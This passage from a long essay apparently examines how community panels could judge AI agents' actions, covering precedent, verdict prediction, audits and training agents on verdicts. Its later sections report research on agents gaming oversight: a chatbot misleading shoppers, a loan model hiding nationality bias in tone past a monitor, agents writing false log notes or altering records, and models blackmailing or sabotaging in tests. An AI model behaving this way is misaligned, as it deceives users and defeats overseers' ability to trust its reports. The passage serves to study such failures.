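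Lawyers avoid some of these problems by using indexes that sort cases by legally relevant facts. Chen and Zhang used embeddings because online communities can't be expected to have such indexes. A language model could build a similar index for agents' actions by labelling the factors in each log. Organisers could then search by both factors and text.

Precedents can also conflict. Suppose a second panel, unaware of the first, excuses an urgent email that sent private data to an outsider and a long mailing list. An agent then sends an email just like the one the first panel judged wrong. The first verdict implies that this email is wrong too, but the second implies that it is acceptable, because the second panel excused an email with a stronger case against it.

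*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a court example of this problem and resolves it using the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) would let judges discard a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. If the first panel's verdict bound the second panel, this approach would discard the second verdict, while a rule favouring the newest verdict would discard the first. A community should therefore choose its rule before a conflict arises, or people will argue for whichever rule favours their side.

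Panels that judge agents are not ranked as courts are, but a ranking could develop from how people use their verdicts. A local panel's verdicts could bind later panels in the same community, and a broader panel's verdicts could take priority when a developer trains a model. When precedents of equal rank conflict, sending the case to a new panel would be better than counting votes. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that such a conflict in law would call for more deliberation.

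### Early mistakes, changing norms and overruling

The first panel to judge a new kind of action will sometimes get it wrong, and a binding precedent extends that mistake to every similar action. If 60% of a community would condemn an action, a random panel of eleven will still excuse it about 25% of the time. Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a civil-law doctrine under which something like binding precedent emerges only after a long series of similar decisions, and suggests that it might be worth exploring for AI.

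Suppose a community makes a precedent binding only if the first three panels agree. If the panels' errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly excuse the action falls to 1.5%. But the chance that all three condemn it is only 43%, so more than half of such questions would remain unsettled. That may be acceptable early on, while panel members are still inexperienced.

Storing automatic decisions as precedents would make early mistakes much harder to correct. For example, software might apply one mistaken verdict to 50 new emails and save each result. A panel later reaches the right answer, but the next search returns 14 of the copies along with the panel's verdict. If the reader selects all 15, the panel's verdict is outvoted 14 to one. Chen and Zhang avoided this problem by using a fixed set of past decisions. A working system should count only verdicts that a panel reached.

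A correct verdict can also become outdated. Chen and Zhang note that a community's norms change as it gains new members, and agents are changing even faster. If a panel condemned the email partly because agents often misjudge what is private, that reason would weaken as agents became better at judging it. To find outdated verdicts, organisers could show a random sample of old cases to new panels each year without telling them the original verdicts. A verdict based on a written rule should lapse if the community repeals the rule.

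When a community no longer accepts a verdict, someone has to overrule it, because distinguishing it from each new case isn't enough. Courts also overrule precedents. Caputo recounts that the US Supreme Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command" in *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. The dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning the principle altogether.

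Verdicts don't settle anything if they are too easy to overrule. If 60% of the community supports a verdict, each new panel of eleven has a 25% chance of overturning it. An operator who could ask for four new panels would have a 68% chance that at least one would overturn it. A panel of 101 would overturn it only about 2% of the time. It makes sense to let an ordinary panel narrow a verdict, because that doesn't change the result of the original case, but to require a much larger panel to overrule one.

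When a verdict is overturned, everyone who relied on it needs to know. Lawyers use a citator, an index that shows whether later courts have affirmed or overturned a decision. Free Law Project (2025), which works to make American court records easier to use, built the foundation of an open-source citator during a six-month project on AI tools. A citator for agents would also need to link each automatic decision to the verdicts behind it, so that software could find the decisions to review. An agent that checks the index before acting could stop following a verdict the same day it is overturned. Its operator shouldn't be penalized because the agent followed the verdict until then.

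## Predicting verdicts on actions nobody has judged

Suppose panels of twelve judge 3,000 cases a year for a group of agents that take ten million actions. At half an hour per case, panel members would spend 18,000 hours, about what ten people work in a year, to judge 0.03% of the actions. Even if each verdict set a precedent for 1,000 similar actions, about seven million actions would have neither a verdict nor a precedent. A model could estimate how a panel would have judged those.

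An alternative to citing a precedent is to fit a statistical model to all past verdicts. The model gives a probability for any new action, such as an 80% chance that a panel would find it unacceptable, even when no past case is similar. But people can't dispute its prediction by arguing that a past case doesn't resemble the new one, as they can with a precedent, because they can't trace the prediction to a particular verdict. The reward models that developers already use are predictors of this kind.

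### Jury learning

Most predictors learn the majority's answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) predicted each person's answer separately, so that users of the system could choose whose opinions counted. The data came from 17,280 people who had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with five people rating each comment. The raters had also stated their race, gender, politics and other characteristics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters disagreed with one another 36% of the time.

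The system works in four steps.

1. **Model each rater.** A neural network combines information about the comment, the rater and the rater's groups to predict a rating, much as a film site predicts what each customer will like.
2. **Allocate the seats.** The user fills twelve seats by characteristic, for example with six women and six men.
3. **Sample many juries.** The system randomly picks raters who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times with new draws.
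4. **Report the median.** The middle value of the 100 averages becomes the verdict, so a few badly modelled jurors have little effect.

The system also reports how many of the sampled juries agreed. If 85 out of 100 call a comment toxic, the verdict depends only a little on which jurors are sampled. But that figure doesn't show whether the model is wrong about nearly every juror, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that taking the median doesn't help much with such mistakes.

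On new comments, the predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from using the raters' identities. For the average rating of ten people, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

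The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable designs had almost three times the share of non-white members found among the original raters, and they changed 13.6% of decisions on average. Decisions changed more often on comments that had divided the raters. However, the researchers compared these juries with the standard classifier, so some of the changes may be due to the different model rather than the makeup of the juries.

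Gordon and colleagues tested the method on comments, not on agents' actions. The method also gives considerable power to whoever allocates the jury's seats. A developer could try one composition after another until a jury excused its agent. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the composition, and a community should also settle it before anyone sees a prediction.

### Knowing the person or knowing the group

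Later research has strengthened the case for modelling individuals. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it an identifying number for each rater improved them much more. Giving it both was no better than giving it the number alone. Neither improved predictions for raters who were not in the training data. The demographic details helped mainly with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique, which suggests that the model used the details to recognise individuals.

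Knowing a person's history doesn't guarantee good predictions of their verdicts either. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used AITA commenters' other comments to predict their verdicts on people's conduct, with accuracy between 66% and 71%. Always guessing NTA would have been about as accurate, since about 70% of the verdicts were NTA.

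A cheaper method is to describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 models. Without a description, the models' ratings best matched those of white, college-educated people. Adding a description tended to move the ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of the minority groups the models were supposed to represent. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no strong demographic bias, but also little benefit from such descriptions. Telling a model to "answer as a software maintainer" is therefore a poor substitute for using maintainers' own past verdicts.

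### AI models as jurors

Some researchers have nevertheless built whole panels from language models. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, describes three AI jurors, instructed to be rigorous, lenient and contrarian, who read the complete transcript of an agent's work. Each scores it from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety and resistance to manipulation, citing the relevant steps. If the scores are far apart, the jurors read one another's reasons and score again. The median becomes the result, and confidence is

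*1 − (highest score − lowest score) ÷ 10*

so scores of 4, 8 and 9 give a result of 8 with a confidence of 0.5. In one test, the jurors caught a medical agent claiming to have escalated a case when its log showed no such action.

This is close to what a panel on agents would do, but Bousetouane, whose company makes the tool, didn't check the scores against human verdicts. The experiment ran the system on a small model and a large one, and their overall scores differed by 0.4 points or less in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, the small model gave a customer support agent 9.0 and the large one gave it 6.6. The three personalities differ only in how they judge, and none represents someone who bears the consequences.

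*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) simulated a full jury discussion, with twelve copies of a language model playing the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one man gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged about one change of vote per run, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout averaged between two and six, depending on the instructions. Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier preference training, but the two models differ in many other ways, and each setting had only three runs. The benchmark was a film script and included no human verdicts on agents' actions. The film is also atypical, because the first-ballot majority usually prevails on real juries.

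*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used a better benchmark, a panel of citizens that South Korea asked in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the subject and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. The researchers gave six recent models the survey records of 498 real respondents and had the models play them in debates, in groups of six. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debates it was between 31% and 49%, so every model's simulated panel reached the opposite conclusion to the real one.

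The simulated citizens also changed their minds when they couldn't see one another's contributions, and final support then differed from the debate result by at most nine points. This seems to conflict with the stubbornness of Ersoz's jurors, but Jang and colleagues also found that characters changed sides much less when they restated their starting position, and most of Ersoz's jurors had a starting vote written into their instructions.

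The study compared the characters with real people, but on energy policy rather than agents' actions. Each character had only five personal details, and their discussion was much thinner than the real panel's. Even so, the result is strong evidence against using a simulated debate to forecast a real one. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments that organisers could then give to a human panel.

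### Checks on agents' actions

A few studies have compared how automated judges and people assess AI systems' actions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a person labelled 100 agent logs without seeing the AI judge's answers, and the person and the judge agreed in 97 cases on whether the agent had exceeded its authority. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person thought this went too far, but the AI judge didn't, because the test had defined the forbidden action as sending a full data export with private material. Agreement is likely to be lower where nobody has defined the forbidden action in advance.

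*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested a rule-based judge that decides whether coding agents have gone beyond their task. On 50 cases that a human relabelled, the judge caught every violation, but the human considered about a quarter of the actions it flagged to be acceptable.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) comes closer to predicting a panel's verdicts. It studies an AI facilitator that decides when to speak in a group discussion. Four people voted on each of 50 decisions, and an AI judge matched the majority on 40. All ten misses were on decisions where fewer than three of the four people agreed. An earlier version of the judge had agreed with people much less often, and training on its judgements taught the facilitator to speak at fixed intervals, which no human voter had endorsed.

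As with AITA verdicts, disagreement among people limits how accurate any predictor can be. Three computer science students labelled 156 scenarios for *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark on when an agent should act, ask permission, request information or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged the actions in advance, without seeing any consequences.

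The people in these checks were annotators and students with nothing at stake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simple form that listed the actions an agent had carried out and asked participants to mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Organisers could collect more relevant data by asking affected communities the same question, then test predictors on the answers.

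### Where prediction fails

**Similar models make similar mistakes.** *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine together were worth only about two independent judges. Their majority answer was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, compared with about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

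More capable models don't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes but did better together than any one of them. Still, a 9–0 vote among AI jurors is much weaker evidence than a 9–0 vote among people who judged separately.

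**New kinds of action have no verdicts to learn from.** When TomWikiAssist named its own operator, no community had ruled on anything similar. A predictor trained on earlier cases would still have produced a prediction, perhaps a confident one, based on cases of humans exposing other humans. The juries sampled in jury learning might not reveal this problem, because one network predicts every juror's verdict.

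**Small groups provide little data.** The 3,000 cases at the start of this section would produce 36,000 votes. If each member judged 20 cases, the minimum in the toxicity data, the pool would have 1,800 people. If 1% of them were maintainers, the model would have to learn maintainers' views from 18 people and 360 votes. Drawing new members by lot for every case makes this worse, because each person then casts only one vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a successor to jury learning, represents each juror as a weighted mixture of a few shared scoring functions. That should reduce the data needed per person, but it could miss a view that no mixture of those functions can express.

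*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating people's ratings as evidence about the right answer and treating them as an exercise of authority. An accurate prediction can replace a panel's verdict if the verdict is only evidence, but if the affected community has a right to decide, a prediction can't replace its decision, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. Real community members can also ask for missing facts or change their minds. Anyone seriously affected by a predicted verdict should therefore be able to have a human panel decide the case, although few will use that right if they don't know a model made the decision.

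### Sending uncertain cases to people

A sensible compromise is to predict the verdicts in routine cases and send the other cases to panels. Organisers should send a case when the predicted vote is nearly even, especially since language models matched AITA voters worst when the voters were divided. They should also send actions that differ greatly from every past case, and actions that could do serious harm, whatever the predicted verdict. Trust-or-Escalate, an existing method that Kohli describes, uses a model's confidence to decide when a person should review its judgement. Confidence alone isn't enough here, because a model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar action.

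Panels will still be short of time. If 1% of predictions for ten million actions are uncertain, that leaves 100,000 uncertain cases. If organisers use 1,000 of the year's 3,000 verdicts to check the predictor, each of the other 2,000 would have to settle 50 of these cases. Organisers would need to group similar cases and use the verdicts as precedents, or have agents ask permission before taking actions whose predicted verdicts are uncertain.

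The predictions to check should be chosen at random and include high-confidence ones, because no one would otherwise look for mistakes among those. Panel members shouldn't see the prediction before they vote. *HAS-Bench* (2026) offers a useful design for checking AI judges of agents' actions, in which two people label each action separately and a third settles disagreements. Its sample of 120 actions is balanced between safe and unsafe ones, so a judge can't score well by calling everything safe.

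An invented example shows why that balance is important. Suppose organisers audit 500 predictions of each kind.

| Prediction | Actions in the year | Errors among 500 audited | Estimated errors in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 9,900,000 | 5 | 99,000 |
| Unacceptable | 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

The predictor is right about 98.8% of the time but misses more than half of the unacceptable actions. It catches about 80,000 and misses an estimated 99,000. The estimate of missed actions is very uncertain because it is based on five errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30,000 to 230,000. Auditing more of the "acceptable" predictions would narrow the range.

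AI judges can replace only some of the human verdicts an audit needs. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Organisers should also give some audited cases to two separate panels. If the panels agree with each other only 85% of the time, a predictor that agrees with them 85% of the time is doing about as well as another panel would. Organisers should report the results separately for each community and type of action, because a predictor can do well on average and still fail one small group. Where the predictor's error rate is too high, human panels should judge the cases until a new audit shows that it has improved.

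## Training an agent on verdicts

A predictor that passes its audit can also serve as the reward model for training an agent. Its mistakes then do more damage, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the predictor overrates. Alternatively, a developer can skip the predictor and train the agent directly on the verdicts. Researchers have tested the components of both methods, but on chatbot answers, software tasks and games, and mostly with automatic judges.

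### From votes to a label

Suppose nine of the twelve members of a panel call an agent's action wrong. The developer can label the log 1, for the majority's answer, or 0.75, for the share of votes. The reward model reads the log and gives a probability *p* that a panel member would call the action wrong. In training, the developer adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss,

*loss = −y × log(p) − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)*

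where *y* is the label and log is the natural logarithm.

| Predicted probability | Loss with the label 0.75 | Loss with the label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.75 if the label is the vote share. If the label is the majority verdict, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so the model learns to make predictions that don't reflect the three dissenting votes. When the model currently predicts 0.9, the vote-share label pushes the prediction down and the majority label pushes it up.

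Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this. If 75% of a community would condemn a certain kind of action, about 95% of random panels of twelve will have a majority against it. A model trained on majority labels therefore learns to predict 95%, while one trained on vote shares learns 75%. Vote shares are the better label whenever the developer has them, and they cost almost nothing to keep. (Jury learning goes further and predicts each person's vote.)

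A share of 0.75 can come from three votes out of four or from 900 out of 1,200. If the developer enters every vote as a separate example, the best prediction is still 0.75, but the larger panel counts for more in training. The share doesn't show how bad the action was, so the developer also needs the panel's severity rating.

### Learning from single verdicts

In the usual reward model, which learns from pairs of answers, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

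*σ(score of A − score of B)*, where *σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% chance that the higher-scored answer is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Comparisons therefore never establish which score counts as acceptable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, but it also needs both answers in each comparison.

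A community verdict covers a single log, which shows what the agent did but not what else it might have done. A developer could pair a log the community condemned with an approved log from another task, but the model might then learn to distinguish between the tasks rather than between good and bad conduct.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each output. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each log, the method first measures how much training has changed its probability:

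*r = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the old model)*

With equal weights on good and bad examples, the loss is then

*1 − σ(β(r − z))* for an approved log, and *1 − σ(β(z − r))* for a condemned one

where *z* is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the old one on average, and *β* controls how quickly the effect levels off. Take *β* = 0.1 and *z* = 0. Before training, *r* is 0 and the loss is 0.5. If training lowers *r* to −20 for a condemned log, the loss falls to 0.12. That sounds like a huge change, but over a log of 2,000 tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes) it makes each token only about 1% less likely.

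KTO matched or beat DPO on models with one billion to 30 billion parameters. One model scored 53.5% on a test of school mathematics after training with KTO, and 40.0% after training with DPO on the same data. KTO still did better than DPO on one model when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples. The experiments used chatbot answers and benchmark questions, so they show only that single labels can be enough, and provide little evidence of how well the method would handle long logs.

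If verdicts start from complaints, far more actions will be condemned than approved. The paper generally recommends weighting the approved examples so that together they count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the condemned ones. With 100 approved and 1,000 condemned logs, each approved log would count 10 to 15 times as much as each condemned one. Where preventing harm matters more, the paper suggests giving the condemned examples more total weight instead. Weighting can't make up for a lack of ordinary actions in the data, which was the problem with judging only harmful cases.

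KTO also treats disagreement differently from a reward model trained on vote shares. If the developer enters all twelve votes with equal weights, the three approvals cancel three of the nine condemnations, and the remaining six push the action's probability down half as hard as a unanimous condemnation would. A six–six split has no effect. A reward model would instead predict 0.5 for that split, which a developer could use to teach the agent to ask before acting. That is a good reason to train a reward model when a community is often divided.

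KTO could also neglect a correct verdict that conflicts with most of the others, because it learns little from an example when the model's probabilities have moved far against the label. The same property protects it from mislabelled data.

### One verdict for two hundred steps

A panel may condemn a log of 200 steps because of one deletion. Working out which steps deserve the blame is called credit assignment, and the simplest training methods don't attempt it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, write the standard loss as

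*loss = −A × (sum of the log probabilities of all the steps)*

where *A* is positive if the attempt did better than average and negative if it did worse. Every step gets the same *A*. In GRPO, a widely used method, the agent attempts a task several times, and *A* is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three attempts score 1 and a fourth scores 0, *A* is about +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. Training then makes all of the fourth attempt's steps less likely, including the 199 good ones.

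Much of this error cancels out over thousands of attempts, because opening a file appears in both good and bad attempts, while deleting the only copy appears mainly in bad ones. Communities will rarely judge that many logs, so a developer would have to generate more attempts in simulation and score them with a reward model. But if all the attempts at a task get the same score, *A* is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

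If panel members have marked the steps they object to, the developer can penalize only those steps. If eight members mark the deletion and three mark an earlier search that missed a folder, each step can get a penalty in proportion to its number of marks. Marks work less well for omissions. If the agent never looked for a backup, there is no step for that failure, and members will probably mark the deletion instead. A written sentence such as "it should have looked for a backup first" identifies the omission.

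### Agents that review their own work

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that an explanation of a finished attempt can be a useful training signal. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt software repairs, look at the available feedback and explain what went right or wrong. They then trained it to reproduce only the explanation, without rewarding its actions or training it to copy them.

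Before training, the model solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. After 1.3 hours of training it solved 49.0%, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. The one-point difference is only five problems and could be chance, but the training took less than a sixth as long as GRPO.

Training on explanations also seemed to favour correct steps over incorrect ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled the steps in a set of earlier attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten rounds of training on explanations, 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones had become more likely. With GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. When Light and colleagues asked the agent to explain how it could have worked more directly, its later attempts took 13% fewer turns, so what the explanations emphasise can affect how the agent acts.

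Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to predict, before a task, what might go wrong. Afterwards, a copy of the same model that could see the finished attempt and the correct answer made the prediction again, and training moved the first prediction closer to the second. In one test with a very small model, all attempts failed in 98% of the groups, so ordinary training had almost no differences in outcome to work with and ended with no successes. Adding the prediction exercise raised the success rate to 60.6%. An agent might learn to anticipate a community's objections in the same way.

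In these attempts, the models explained their own work, and the feedback came from tests or known answers rather than a community's judgment. A model can check whether its repair passed a test, but it would need the panel's reasons, not just its own log, to find out that the maintainers were saving the task for a beginner.

### How far written reasons carry

Advocates of internal courts at AI companies rely heavily on the idea that models can learn a lot from a few good explanations. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, write that research from Meta and Anthropic has shown that "very few examples of very high quality" let models apply moral norms to very different cases. They expect a court's opinions to supply hundreds of such examples.

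*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers strong evidence for training on reasons. The researchers tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

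A set of three million tokens worked just as well as the larger set of 85 million. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice but took no action itself. The model trained on this smaller set also behaved better in a broader assessment. This is the most important result for verdicts because it shows that reasons learned in one setting can affect actions in a very different one.

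Three million tokens is still about 2.2 million words, or 500 court opinions averaging 4,400 words each. Ordinary panels could also produce that much text. The earlier example had 36,000 votes a year on 3,000 cases, and a 60-word reason for each vote would add up to about the same amount.

The quality of the advice would be harder to match. The most important step in preparing it was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. A developer could have a model rewrite a panel's hurried comments in the same way, but this might replace the community's reasons with the company's. Panel members should at least see the rewritten version and be able to reject it.

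Other research also suggests that explanations affect what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about a written specification before their usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that specifications explaining the values behind rules worked better than lists of rules. Similarly, a verdict against an agent that emailed a customer could teach it to protect private data or to avoid email, depending on the reason given.

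*MoralReason* (2025) trained models on 680 human-annotated moral scenarios, rewarding both their decisions and reasoning in line with a chosen ethical theory. It reports that the reasoning carried over to new scenarios. But a model rewarded for its arguments may learn only to sound thoughtful. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own ratings of competing moral arguments, and concludes that this makes models "decisive but pliable". A developer should therefore test what an agent does after such training, and give little weight to how well it argues.

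### Judging before or after the consequences

Panels judge decisions more fairly when they don't know the outcome. For training, two studies from 2025 appear to give opposite advice about this.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In one version, a language model playing the customer rated the advice immediately. In the other, it first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase. Afterward, 200 people tried the trained chatbots.

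| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings had learned to mislead them. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when none did. A rater who has to guess how a purchase will turn out relies on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. It can't influence a simulation this way if the simulation leaves out what it said.

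Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took the opposite approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step partly for the rewards that come later, which gives an agent a reason to set up cheating in advance. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the reward for a step is

*immediate reward + the overseer's approval*

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The actual later results don't count.

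In one of their experiments, a model processed made-up loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and to base its decision on the tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

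The cheating came back when the researchers based approval on results. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and scored the summary by that decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through tone as well. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result to argue that future systems people can't easily oversee shouldn't be trained on feedback given after the consequences are known.

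The two studies differ in what the AI could manipulate. The shopping chatbot could mislead the rater but couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution, while the loan model could exploit the way its results were scored. Feedback after the consequences is therefore better when the agent can't influence how someone measures them, such as when a person tries to restore a backup that an agent says it made. Judging steps in advance is safer when the agent can influence the measurement. For example, if an agent that handles complaints also chooses which customers get a satisfaction survey, and the developer trains it on the results, it can learn to survey only happy customers. A panel judging without seeing the results would have no good reason to approve that choice.

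The shoppers learned afterwards that the television lacked 8K resolution, but this was already true when the chatbot recommended it. An investigator could check such facts and add them to the case file without revealing what happened next. A panel would then know that the backup the agent relied on didn't exist, but not whether anyone lost files. This should give much of both benefits by limiting lying without rewarding luck, though neither study tested it.

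MONA rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattery, so each step has to be small enough for someone to judge. A panel can't approve 200 steps for every task, so a reward model trained on earlier verdicts would have to score most of them. If the panels knew the outcomes when they gave those verdicts, training could again depend partly on results. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

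### When the log is written for the judge

Training on approval rewards whatever wins approval, including persuasion. Among the demonstrations of reward hacking in language models, Farquhar and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by Williams and colleagues. RLHF is training on human ratings. The 2025 shopping experiment added evidence from real people, who were just as satisfied with the misleading chatbot until they learned the facts.

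A serious problem with training on community verdicts is that the agent writes part of the evidence, including the plans and explanations in its log. Suppose two agents delete the same folder without looking for a backup, but one of them first writes "backup confirmed" in its log. If panels believe the note, they will condemn that agent less often. Training on their verdicts will then make false notes more common, even if no one intends this, and the deletions may continue.

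Agents can produce misleading records even without approval training. In simulated deployments, Anthropic has found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The software that carries out an agent's commands should therefore keep its own record, which the agent can't edit, and the case file should show that record separately from the agent's commentary. In the backup example, the panel would then see a note but no record of a search.

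A separate record doesn't reveal every problem. The loan model's summaries were accurate enough to pass, and its bias was only in the tone. Training the agent to satisfy a monitor can make this worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. It makes sense to keep some checks out of training. Investigators could examine a random sample of approved logs in depth and use their findings to decide whether to continue training, but not as a reward. If approval rises while investigators still find as many problems as before, the agent has probably learned to please the panel.

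### Learning norms from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) came closest to training agents on a group's judgements of particular actions. Their agents played computer games in which they could punish one another with a "zapping" beam. Each agent saw every punishment in the group and used these to train a classifier, with the same cross-entropy loss as above, to predict what the group would punish. The agent earned a small bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and lost twice as much for punishing anything else.

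In one game, berries grew faster when most of them were the same colour. Half of the agents preferred red berries, half preferred green, and all preferred eating to planting. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after losses from punishments. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A few agents happened to plant blue early on, others punished those who didn't, and the classifiers learned to continue the pattern. Consistent sanctions are therefore weak evidence that a norm is good for the group.

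In a second game, agents did better when they learned from all the group's punishments than when they learned only from those they had seen. This result supports publishing verdicts so that agents and their developers can learn from cases elsewhere.

The classifier also had to stop learning partway through. When Vinitsky and colleagues let it continue, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. They suggest that once the agents stopped misbehaving, the classifier saw no more examples of the misbehaviour and may have stopped classifying it as disapproved. The same could happen to a reward model that a developer updates only with recent verdicts. Freezing the model would prevent this, but would also keep it from adapting when the community's norms change. Keeping old verdicts in the training data, except those a later panel has overruled, should work better.

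The judges in these games were other agents, and their disapproval was easy to identify. If an agent could have punished another and didn't, the researchers counted that as approval. In a real community, silence may mean only that nobody noticed the action. A developer who treated every edit without a complaint as approved would teach the agent that undetected harm is acceptable.

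## Using verdicts to oversee agents already at work

A site or an operator can act on a single verdict the same day, without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

### Sanctions and remedies

| Remedy | Who can carry it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the damage | Whoever controls the site or the records | Nobody can restore a lost only copy or a leaked secret |
| Restrict access, for example by removing permission to delete | The site or the operator | The agent can still do the same thing elsewhere |
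| Suspend the agent | The site, the operator or the developer | The operator can open a new account |
| Compensate the victim | The operator or the developer | Someone has to find them, and they need the money |
| Change a rule | The community, or the operator in the agent's instructions | It helps only future victims |

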